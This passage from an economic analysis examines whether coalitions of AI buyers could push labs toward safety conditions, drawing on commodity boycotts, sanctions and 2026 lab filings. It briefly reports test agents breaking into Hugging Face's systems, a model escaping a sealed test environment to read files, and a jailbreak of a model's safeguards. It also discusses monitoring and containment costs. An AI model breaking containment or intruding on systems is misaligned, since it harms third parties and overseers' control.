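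A lab could likewise move work outside a condition's scope. It might license a model from a developer that the coalition does not inspect, or leave the dangerous experiments to an affiliate and use only the results. A firm-wide condition would have to cover these suppliers and affiliates too, or the lab could comply as the fattening ranches did.

### How much room palm oil's remaining buyers leave

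Palm oil passes through a small number of refiners, so they could in principle apply the same kind of pressure as the soy traders. By about 2020, refiners with no-deforestation policies had roughly four fifths of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, which grow most of the world's palm oil. But a plantation they reject can still sell to the remaining refiners, many of whose customers set no such condition.

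The refiners with the remaining fifth of capacity may be able to buy all the palm oil from newly cleared land. If that oil were 5% of the total, they could buy all of it with capacity to spare, and no plantation would have to change. This is the reshuffling condition for California's sea bass, applied to the buyers who set no conditions. Clearing for palm oil in Indonesia did fall during the 2010s, but palm oil prices were also low for much of the decade and the government restricted new plantations, so it is hard to say how much the other refiners' conditions contributed.

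By the same arithmetic, the soy moratorium should have failed. Buyers outside it handled about 10% of Amazon soy, while soy that violated it was only 1.4% of what farmers grew, so farmers could have sold those buyers several times as much non-compliant soy. Distance is one likely reason they did not. A farmer deciding whether to clear a field could not count on finding an outside buyer nearby, and trucking soy a long way is expensive. Distance would not help a coalition of AI buyers in this way.

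### Russian crude: the same volume for less money

The sanctions on Russian oil test whether a seller can keep its volume and still lose revenue. In December 2022 the European Union stopped buying most Russian crude that arrived by sea. The G7 countries also barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian seaborne crude unless it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Russia's export volumes held up well. India, which had bought very little Russian crude before the invasion of Ukraine, became one of Russia's main customers, alongside China.

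These customers paid much less than the market price. In early 2023, Russia's main export blend sold for roughly $30 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. The gap had been a dollar or two before the war, and by the end of 2023 it had narrowed to about half its peak.

A simple formula shows what such a discount does. If outsiders take up everything the coalition withdrew, but every unit now sells for a fraction $d$ less than before, the seller loses $dR$ of its revenue $R$. The coalition had provided $sR$, so the replacement rate is

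$$r = 1-\frac{d}{s}$$

In an example with round numbers similar to those in the Russian case, the coalition bought half of the output. If the price falls by 30%, from $80 a barrel to $56, $r$ is 40%. If the discount later shrinks to 15%, $r$ rises to 70%, while leakage stays at 100%.

So the pattern that price theory predicts occurs in a real market, and the seller's loss can shrink within a year or so as it finds more buyers. But the oil case doesn't show how large a lab's loss would be. Part of the Russian discount compensated buyers for longer voyages and the legal risk of handling the oil, neither of which has a close counterpart in selling AI. Governments also enforced the cap through shipping and insurance, a power that private customers lack.

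The lost revenue did not stop Russia from continuing the war, either, even when the discount was widest. A seller can refuse a condition despite large losses if meeting it would mean giving up something it values more. A lab might also refuse if it expected that accepting a condition would put it permanently behind its rivals.

The embargo also let Indian refiners buy oil for less than their European competitors paid. If a coalition of AI buyers withdrew and labs cut prices in response, banks outside the coalition would pay less than members, and some members might be tempted to leave.

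### Public buyers with small shares

Chiappinelli and colleagues found that American contractors cut their emissions per dollar of assets by about 5% after winning recycled-materials contracts. The average winner earned $12.9 million a year from these contracts, about 0.04% of its total revenue of $30.9 billion. That is far too little to make most companies change how they work if the contract was all they stood to lose.

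Emissions per dollar of assets fell by 13% among winners with above-median revenue from the contracts, compared with 4.6% for the rest. The hope of winning later contracts may also have mattered more than the first contract, since agencies favour the product with the most recycled content. The fall became clear in the second year after the first win, which fits the time a company needs to change its production.

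However, the winners were larger than the comparison companies, which won no such contracts, and were already growing faster before their first win. Their emissions per dollar of assets could have fallen because their assets grew, even if their factories ran as before. The two groups' similar trends in that ratio before the first win count against that explanation. Their trends in private sales were not similar, so Chiappinelli and colleagues call the rise in those sales suggestive and do not claim that the contracts caused it. This makes the evidence against Marron's crowding-out theory, which rests on private sales not shrinking, weaker than the evidence for a change in production, which rests on the fall in emissions per dollar. Total emissions fell by an estimated 21%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero.

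In California, private buyers seem to have followed public ones instead of offsetting their effect. Some cities required their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet a green standard. Simcoe and Toffel (2014) compared these cities with similar ones that had no such rule. According to a summary by Chiappinelli and colleagues, the rules stimulated private demand for green buildings. One plausible reason is that architects and suppliers who learn to meet the standard for city buildings can then offer the same skills to private clients. Methods for testing AI models might spread in the same way.

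Prices in federal purchasing also suggest that suppliers or agencies learn. Brogaard and colleagues found a premium of 20.7% on an agency's first green contract for a given product in a given state, and 5.7% on later ones. The premium disappeared after about ten purchases. If an AI coalition pays a premium at first and none a few years later, it may still be having an effect, because the one-time costs may be over.

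Each additional green clause raised a contract's cost by about 15%. The premium was 28.5% when public concern about climate change was hard to predict, compared with 10.9% when it was easier to predict. Brogaard and colleagues suggest that suppliers charge more when they are unsure whether demand for green products will last. A coalition with a few fixed conditions should therefore pay less than one that keeps revising a long list.

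### Why the cases give no common threshold

| Case | Buyers' share | How easily sellers can separate supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soy moratorium | 90% of trade in Amazon soy | With difficulty where fields are monitored | Deforestation on soy land about 35% lower, before distant leakage |
| Cattle agreements | Nearly 75% of inspected meatpackers, but the G4 had 26% of the market in Pará | Easily, through other ranches or slaughterhouses | No average effect by 2014 in one study, 15% less cattle-driven clearing in another |
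| Palm oil policies | About four fifths of refining capacity | Fairly easily, through the remaining refiners | Clearing fell, but the cause is unclear |
| Russian crude | About half of crude exports | Easily, by sending tankers elsewhere | Volumes held up, prices fell, and conduct did not change |
| US recycled-materials contracts | About 0.04% of the average winner's revenue | Possible, but agencies favour the highest recycled content | Emissions per dollar of assets down about 5%, change in total emissions uncertain |
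| California building rules | The city's own new buildings | Easily, one building at a time | Private demand for green buildings rose |

These cases show no common threshold for the share of sales that buyers need to change a seller's conduct. Production changed after a buyer that accounted for 0.04% of revenue set conditions, while buyers that took half of a country's crude exports did not get the conduct they wanted. How easily sellers can separate supply for these buyers from the rest explains the contrast between soy and cattle somewhat better. It does not explain the Californian result, where developers could easily have ignored the city's standard but chose not to.

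The shares are also not comparable. The threshold formula uses the coalition's share of one vendor's revenue, and only the figures for federal contracts and Russian oil approximate this. The 90% for soy is a share of regional trade, and the 75% for cattle counts companies regardless of their size. A rancher next to a slaughterhouse whose owner has not signed can ignore the agreement even if signatories own every other plant in the state.

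Comparing Brazil's cattle states is not enough to find a threshold, even though they sell the same product and differ in coverage. Pará had the lowest G4 share and the most deforestation, but the low share may not be the cause. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs found that slaughterhouse companies bought plants in areas with more deforestation both before and after the agreements, so where a company operates is related to local deforestation. To find a threshold, researchers would need many similar markets in which the coalition's share varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome being measured.

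Well-known coalitions are also a selected sample. Researchers have studied the soy moratorium closely partly because it lasted, covered most of a market and left a satellite record. Rausch and Gibbs write that most corporate no-deforestation commitments lack a clear path to implementation, are too narrow and allow too much leakage to reduce deforestation significantly. Commitments that collapsed within a year may never have been studied at all. Some successes must be missing too, such as suppliers who changed after a private warning, but these are probably fewer than the unstudied failures. The 35% estimate for soy is therefore a poor forecast for a new coalition of AI buyers, particularly one that cannot independently check what the labs do.

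## Company accounts: who buys frontier AI and who could replace a lost customer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. The accounts give actual values for two inputs to the threshold formula, revenue and the contribution margin, and indirect evidence on a third, the replacement rate. OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so the public knows much less about its customers.

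### Who pays the labs

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, included results only up to June. An amendment a week later added the third quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue from July to September was $16,956 million, up from $11,555 million in the previous quarter and $1,382 million a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

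Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each token they use. These fees brought in about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80% of revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Most of the rest comes from subscriptions.

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue from January to September 2026, and none provided more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, up from about 950 a year earlier. Of those 11,900, more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million, and about 250 spent at least $10 million.

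About 48% of Anthropic's sales in 2026 went through cloud companies' online marketplaces, mainly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of sales in 2025 (Reuters, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). Government agencies provide less than 1% of yearly revenue (Mint, *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*).

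OpenAI says businesses now provide over half of its revenue. Consumers therefore matter more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, so a coalition of businesses would probably make up a smaller share of OpenAI's sales than of Anthropic's.

### What each group of outsiders could absorb

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, a coalition that provided 10% of its revenue would spend about $6.8 billion a year. The four groups of outsiders could replace very different amounts of that spending.

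Defence agencies could replace the least of the lost revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum was about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in $200 million every 26 hours. Replacing the coalition's spending would take 34 such contracts a year, each spent in full. Government agencies as a whole would have to increase their spending with Anthropic more than tenfold. Public procurement is also slow, and a lab may have to build a separate system for classified work before it earns anything. Anthropic's prospects are worse than its rivals' because the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in early 2026.

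However, a government's opinion of a lab can matter more than how much the government buys. Anthropic warned investors that officials' attitudes towards it could affect its relationships with commercial customers and partners. A lab might therefore refuse a coalition's conditions in order to please a defence ministry that buys very little from it.

Foreign buyers are a larger group. If they still account for a little over a third of Anthropic's sales, as in 2025, those sales would have to rise by almost 30%, on top of their normal growth, to replace the coalition's spending. A lab can serve most of these customers from its existing data centres within days, though it might have to offer a discount to compete with much cheaper open models. Governments can also block these sales suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models,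 and the company disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions.

Consumers could use up the spare chips much more easily than they could replace the revenue. At $20 a month, bringing in $6.8 billion a year would take 28 million new subscribers. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025 and about $3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company could raise its usage limits overnight, and existing subscribers would soon use the freed chips, but they would pay the same monthly price. Leakage would then be close to 100% and the replacement rate close to zero. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it has more people it could persuade to start paying.

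Businesses that set no conditions are the most likely replacement for the coalition. They already provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and a company that pays by usage can double its purchases in a day without signing anything. Anthropic's total revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, more than three times what the coalition would spend in a quarter. Anthropic also offers large customers lower prices if they commit to a minimum spend over several years, so it could sell the spare capacity at a discount without lowering the price for everyone.

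Anthropic could also replace lost demand by allowing distillation, in which other developers train their own models on Claude's output. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, and that the amended filing gives no further detail on its effect on revenue. Relaxing those limits might put spare chips to use quickly, but it would also help other developers build capable models, and some of them may be less careful than Anthropic. A coalition's withdrawal could then increase risk even if total use of Claude did not change.

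### Whether customers are waiting for chips

Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it could serve. Its spending supports this. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable long-term ones. These contracts were the main reason it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. A company with idle chips would be unlikely to pay that premium. If customers are waiting, they would take the coalition's place at full price, and $r$ would be close to 1.

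But a lab can be short of chips without having a long queue of paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. All of this work shares one pool of chips, so Anthropic's decision to do so much research causes part of the shortage.

Suppose a coalition that provides 20% of Anthropic's revenue leaves, and its members' use of chips is proportional to their spending. Their departure frees about 5% of the company's computing. If Anthropic moves all of it to training and research, the computing available for that work rises by about 8%. Outsiders buy nothing extra, so $L$ and $r$ are both zero, but the coalition has slightly sped up development of the next model. Anthropic could instead keep its research at the same level and buy less short-term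 computing, which would recover part of its loss.

Third-quarter prices also cast some doubt on a long queue of customers, since a vendor with far more customers than it can serve has little reason to discount. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue compared with the second quarter. This is only about 3% of what sales would otherwise have been, and lower running costs may explain some of it.

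Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The newsletter thezvi attributes this partly to Anthropic having weaker models at a time when OpenAI had released an impressive one. If that is right, demand, as well as chip supply, limited Anthropic's sales for part of the quarter. The evidence therefore supports a high replacement rate for a small coalition, whose purchases a modest queue of customers could replace, but not for one that accounts for a third of revenue.

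### Growth and replacement

A fast-growing lab can regain lost revenue without having replaced it. If revenue grows by a fraction $a$ each quarter, a lab that loses a fraction $x$ of its revenue is back at its old level after $t$ quarters:

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-x)}{\ln(1+a)}$$

At 47% growth a quarter, Anthropic would regain a 10% revenue loss in about 25 days. But if the new customers would have come anyway, revenue would still be 10% below what it would have been without the loss, and $r$ would be zero. In that case, its managers might see the recovery and mistakenly conclude that the coalition had done them no harm.

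Suppose Anthropic's revenue growth slows to 20% a quarter, which is plausible because the company expects its growth rate to decline. If the coalition then left, Anthropic would return to its previous revenue level in 53 days, but its revenue over the next four quarters would be $10.9 billion lower than if the coalition had stayed.

The departing customers might also have grown faster than the rest. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even after counting those who left or cut back. That rate cannot last long, but a bank that spends $10 million this year may well have been on course to spend much more, in which case its past bills would understate what the lab loses.

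Whether growth counts as replacement depends on what limits it. If Anthropic can sell everything its chips can produce, the coalition's departure lets in customers it would otherwise have turned away, revenue returns to its old path, and $r$ is 1. If Anthropic has enough chips for everyone who wants to buy, the new customers would have come anyway, and the loss remains. Revenue rises quickly in both cases, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. A shorter waiting list or looser usage limits after the coalition leaves would be better evidence of replacement.

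### What the computing commitments change

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. By early November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, contracted revenue still to come was about $10.8 billion, less than two months' sales at the third-quarter pace.

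This mismatch makes the threat to withdraw partly credible because most members could leave quickly without breaking a contract, but they might find it harder to manage without the service. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* describes a survey of 500 American executives, according to which 47% of companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service tomorrow.

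The commitments mean that the lab still has to pay for chips when it loses a sale and doesn't replace it. But this affects the threshold less than you would expect from the headline figure, because serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Cloud companies also kept 16 cents of each dollar that went through their marketplaces in 2025, or about 8 cents per dollar across all sales. If Anthropic avoids both costs when it loses a customer, it loses its contribution margin, about 77 cents per dollar of lost revenue. If it still has to pay for the chips, it loses 92 cents, so non-cancellable contracts raise its loss by about a fifth.

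For the lab's decision about one group of customers, the first half's gross margin of 77% is a better figure than one that includes research costs, because training a model costs the same whether or not the coalition buys it. Some analysts would use a lower margin. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, points out that models released in the previous six months produced over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so the company has to keep developing new ones to keep selling. Counting half of research costs as a cost of sales, which is a fair way to judge the long-run health of the business, would cut the margin to about 55%.

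Not all of Anthropic's commitments are fixed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes deals with SpaceXAI that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that the company can cancel at least one SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Its $110 billion agreement with Amazon runs until 2036. From 2027, Anthropic could therefore shed some capacity within a few months of losing a coalition, but it would have to find a use for the rest.

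The same contracts could end the shortage. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, about one and a half times annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it. If that happens, a coalition with little leverage in late 2026 could have much more.

Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money in the meantime. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but strong demand let the company sell about 980 million at $83. That raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement added $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).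 With these reserves, Anthropic could afford to refuse a coalition's conditions even if the coalition made refusal unprofitable.

The listing may still make managers more sensitive to lost revenue. At $83 a share, the shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion, or 16 times annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors kept to that ratio, an unreplaced loss of 10% of revenue would reduce the company's value by about $110 billion, but its yearly profit by only about $5 billion. Public shareholders could not force a change of policy, because the co-founders control 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But the co-founders and many employees also own shares, so they would lose money if the share price fell.

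### A threshold from real figures

Besides revenue ($67.8 billion) and margin (77%), the formula requires the yearly cost of complying ($C$), the revenue share of outsiders who would leave ($g$) and the replacement rate. Anthropic's accounts don't include any of these three, so the costs in the table below are guesses. The middle row uses the same guesses as the Birch example.

| Cost of the conditions | $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.8$ | $r=0.9$ |
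|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year, and no outsiders leave | 2% | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| $3 billion a year, and outsiders worth 1% of revenue leave | 7% | 13% | 34% | 67% |
| $7 billion a year, and outsiders worth 5% of revenue leave | 18% | 37% | 92% | No coalition suffices |

These figures assume that Anthropic stops paying to serve the customers it loses. If it still had to pay for the chips, the thresholds would be up to a sixth lower.

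The high thresholds at $r=0.9$ are hard to believe, because Anthropic would need outsiders ready to spend another $41 billion a year to replace nine tenths of the revenue from a coalition that provides 67% of its total. A limited queue of waiting customers is more realistic. If the queue could replace at most 10% of Anthropic's revenue at full price, and nobody else would replace any, the middle row's threshold would be about 17%. A queue worth a third of revenue, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter, would raise the threshold to 40%.

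For conditions as costly as those in the middle row, a reasonable range for $s^*$ is therefore about 13% to 40%. The lower end assumes that outsiders replace half of the lost revenue, and the upper end assumes the longer queue. A coalition with cheaper demands could succeed with much less. A better estimate of $C$ or $r$ could change this range a lot, but revenue and the margin are known well enough that correcting them would hardly change it.

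The cost of complying depends mostly on what the coalition asks for. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but would slow development only if the whole industry did. If so, a demand for evaluators would add almost nothing to Anthropic's costs, and the coalition would be paying for something it would get anyway. Slowing down alone could cost Anthropic far more than $7 billion, because the company claims it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. Even a short delay to new models could be expensive, since recent ones bring in over 80% of revenue.

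Anthropic might also depart from the formula. As a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against responsible AI development, and it has already delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. It might accept some conditions at a loss, or refuse profitable ones if its founders thought their own safety judgement better than the coalition's.

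Competition could lower the threshold considerably. If four equal vendors had plenty of spare chips and the middle row's costs, and $r$ were 0.8, a coalition supplying about 2% of each vendor's revenue would be enough to persuade the first vendor to comply. This would not apply to a lab that is short of chips, unless it takes chips from its own research.

### Who would have to join

Anthropic's five largest customers average about 5% of revenue each, so three of them might be enough to reach the lower end of the range. The upper end would require all five plus other customers worth another 15% of revenue.

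A coalition would have difficulty reaching 13% of Anthropic's revenue without the largest customers. Revenue over the year to September was about $35 billion, so 13% is $4.6 billion. A coalition of banks, hospitals and manufacturers spending $10 million each that year would have needed 460 members, but only about 250 customers of any kind spent that much or more. Excluding the top five, those customers could have reached 13% only if they had all joined and had spent an average of about $19 million each. A coalition of 1,000 clinics spending $100,000 each would have accounted for 0.3% of revenue.

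A coalition would therefore probably need some very large buyers, and they may be the least willing to join. Anthropic does not name its five largest customers. Some may be software companies that build Claude into products for thousands of other businesses, in which case the coalition would need a flow-down clause covering everything they buy. Others could be cloud companies, since Amazon and Google are both customers and investors, each with a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. All three would have mixed motives about pressuring the company.

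If Amazon listed only models that met the conditions, some businesses would switch to a compliant model for convenience, but others would buy Claude directly from Anthropic. Only the demand that would switch counts towards the threshold, so the cloud marketplaces are not a coalition with 48% of demand.

Buying through a cloud company can also change how much a lab loses when a customer withdraws. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends a dollar this way, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI records only its own share, about 20 cents. After the cloud company's fee and the cost of serving the customer, Anthropic keeps roughly 69 cents. Cancelling the same cloud purchase could therefore cost Anthropic more than three times as much profit as it would cost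 OpenAI. A coalition that wanted to pressure OpenAI would do better to recruit companies that buy from it directly.

Resale also makes it hard for the coalition to see who is buying. Anthropic contracts directly with marketplace customers and should know who most of them are, but the cloud companies often collect the money. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. A member's accounts may show only a payment to Amazon that covers storage, servers and several labs' models. The member could close its Anthropic account, announce that it had left, and keep using Claude through the cloud. To measure its share of demand, the coalition would need each member's cloud usage broken down by model, and the same records from any software supplier that buys AI for a member.

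## Product evidence: which safety practices a lab can vary by customer

The separate service that Birch could offer instead of changing its conduct was hypothetical, as were its costs, but real labs already sell one model in several versions. If a hospital group asks for a stricter filter on dangerous requests, the lab can apply it to that group's accounts only. But if the group asks the lab to encrypt its stored models, outsiders benefit too, because they use the same models. A coalition that asks only for filters could get everything it wants without changing how the lab develops AI.

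Whether a lab can vary a safety practice by customer depends mostly on when the practice takes effect. A lab can vary practices that take effect when a request comes in, because it knows which account sent the request. During training and testing, there are no customers to tell apart. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call the point at which two versions of a product diverge a fork. A late fork is usually cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to restrict what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An early fork, such as training on different data, can require building a second system.

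| Practice | When it takes effect | Cheapest way to satisfy only the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | When a customer sends a request | Set different limits on members' accounts |
| Refusal filters | When a customer sends a request | Apply a stricter filter to members' accounts |
| Data retention | After the request | Write a different period into members' contracts |
| Access tiers | When the lab approves an account | Keep members on the stricter tier |
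| Starting or pausing training | Before release | Train a separate model for members |
| Containment of agents in tests | Before release | Contain only the tests of members' model |
| Security of model weights | From training onwards | Give members a model with its own weights and secure only that one |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Before release | No obvious way, since members do not use these models |
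| Outside evaluators inside the lab | Throughout development | Show them only the work on members' model |

(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own.)

### Versions that labs already sell

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have different safeguards but identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. The blocking happens within a single conversation. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the earlier Fable 5 passed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry to a less capable model.

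OpenAI separates users of GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), advanced cybersecurity work is open at first only to a small group of testers, and later to customers in the Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a version that refuses more than the default. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained this adjustment into the model, so a stricter version does not need separate weights.

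Anthropic went further with Claude Gov, a set of models it introduced in June 2025 for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when handling classified material, though Anthropic said they had passed the same safety tests as its other models. The Pentagon still objected to Anthropic's remaining limits on military use, so making a separate version for a customer does not guarantee that the customer will accept it.

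With such systems, a lab could meet a coalition's demand for stricter filters within days and at little cost. Meeting a demand that no customer get a looser version would cost far more. Fortune (2026) reports that customers with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Removing that access could also make other people less safe, because these customers use it to find and repair flaws in their software.

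A coalition that approves a specific model version could easily miss some of the models its members use. Claude Security, which searches a company's code for weaknesses, runs on Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic offers it to every customer on its Enterprise plan. A bank could therefore rely on Mythos without direct access to it.

Labs do not always vary a practice by customer when they could. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards, though a contract could easily set a shorter period for one customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that the requirement has real drawbacks with customers. A hospital may want its data deleted sooner to protect its patients, so a coalition of hospitals might press the lab to weaken this safeguard.

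### Practices that reach every customer

OpenAI says Astra could cause severe harm through cyberattacks if a malicious user misused it or if the model took unauthorised actions without being asked. Such unauthorised actions can happen during development as well as after release, so filters on customers' accounts are not enough to prevent them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark, with no customer involved, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

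OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what the company changed afterwards. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also put stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet. By September it was encrypting saved copies of Astra-class models, and staff could not use a model until it had passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended. Every buyer of Astra gets a model developed under these rules, whether or not they asked for them.

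OpenAI did all this without a coalition, so buyers who agreed in September 2026 to ask for the same measures would have changed very little. Their agreement might still have been useful later, because many of these measures slow research down, and a lab under pressure from a rival could drop them without its customers noticing any difference in the product. Contracts that required the lab to keep the measures would make dropping them more expensive.

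Anthropic assesses the risks of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 together. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Separately, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sealed environment and read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. Selling a coalition only Fable would not have prevented that incident. It also would not reduce the danger of theft, because the two models share the same weights, and a thief would get them without the separate programs that screen customers' requests.

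But a lab can vary many of these practices by model. OpenAI applies its strictest security to work on Astra and to all cyber-related work, and requires its new monitoring only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. So a lab could in principle develop one model carefully for the coalition and another carelessly for everyone else.

The main obstacle is the cost of doing the work twice. Anthropic spent more than $7.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Tom's Hardware estimates that about two-thirds of that went on training, research and internal use. A second development programme a fifth as large would therefore cost at least $1.9 billion a year in computing alone. A lab could avoid most of that cost by giving the coalition an old model, as Alder did.

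### The June 2026 export order

Labs can only separate customers by characteristics they can check. The US order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 applied to foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and took effect immediately. Anthropic knew which account each request came from but, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so American customers lost both models too.

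The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same things, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and also interrupts more harmless coding work. When Fable came back on 1 July, the new filter applied to users everywhere. The government's complaint had changed the product for all customers without Anthropic needing to change the underlying model.

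This is only partly encouraging for a coalition, because a lab could easily identify a bank that buys directly and has an account and a contract. It would have more trouble identifying a member that uses the model through another company's software, since the lab may see only the software company. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the cost of telling customers apart also depends on the penalty for a mistake. A single foreign user could have put Anthropic in breach of a government order, while a coalition would probably forgive a few misdirected requests.

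Lack of time was also part of the problem, and an executive quoted by ITPro described a complete shutdown as the only way to comply in time. Two weeks after the order, the government approved the return of Mythos to selected American organisations, so access could already be limited to a small, vetted group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If labs build them, a similar order might no longer affect everyone. Governments may also ask labs to separate customers from the start. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

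### When one market's rules spread to others

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for when the European Union's strict standards become the worldwide norm. A coalition that asks for a firm-wide change hopes for a similar result. Greenleaf warns in *EU AI Act* that people often use the term loosely, because some European laws apply abroad by their own terms. A coalition has no legal authority, so the useful comparison is with companies that choose to apply European rules elsewhere.

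Siegmann and Anderljung split that choice into two decisions. The company decides whether to stay in the European market, and if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version in other places too. For a lab facing a coalition, the replacement rate largely settles whether it stays. If it does, it will apply the condition to all its customers when that costs less than keeping two versions. A simplified form of their comparison is

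$$k(1-s)R + mgR < F$$

where $k$ is the extra cost of applying the condition for each dollar that outsiders spend, and $F$ is the yearly cost of maintaining two versions and telling customers apart. As before, $R$ is the lab's revenue, $s$ the coalition's share of it, $m$ the contribution margin, and $g$ the share of revenue that comes from outsiders who would leave.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its research models adds roughly 20% to the computing those models use. Suppose monitoring customers' use adds the same proportion to the cost of serving them, and a lab has Anthropic's annualized revenue of $67.8 billion and spends 15 cents of each dollar on serving customers. Then $k$ is 3 cents per dollar of revenue. If the coalition provides 20% of revenue, monitoring all other customers costs about $1.6 billion a year. Switching the monitor off for them would cost little and save that amount,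 so on cost alone the lab would monitor only the coalition.

The opposite is true of sealed test environments, because their cost is fixed and $k$ is therefore zero. To exempt outsiders, the lab would have to run a second, unsealed research programme. It would do that only if the sealed programme were so slow that many outsiders left.

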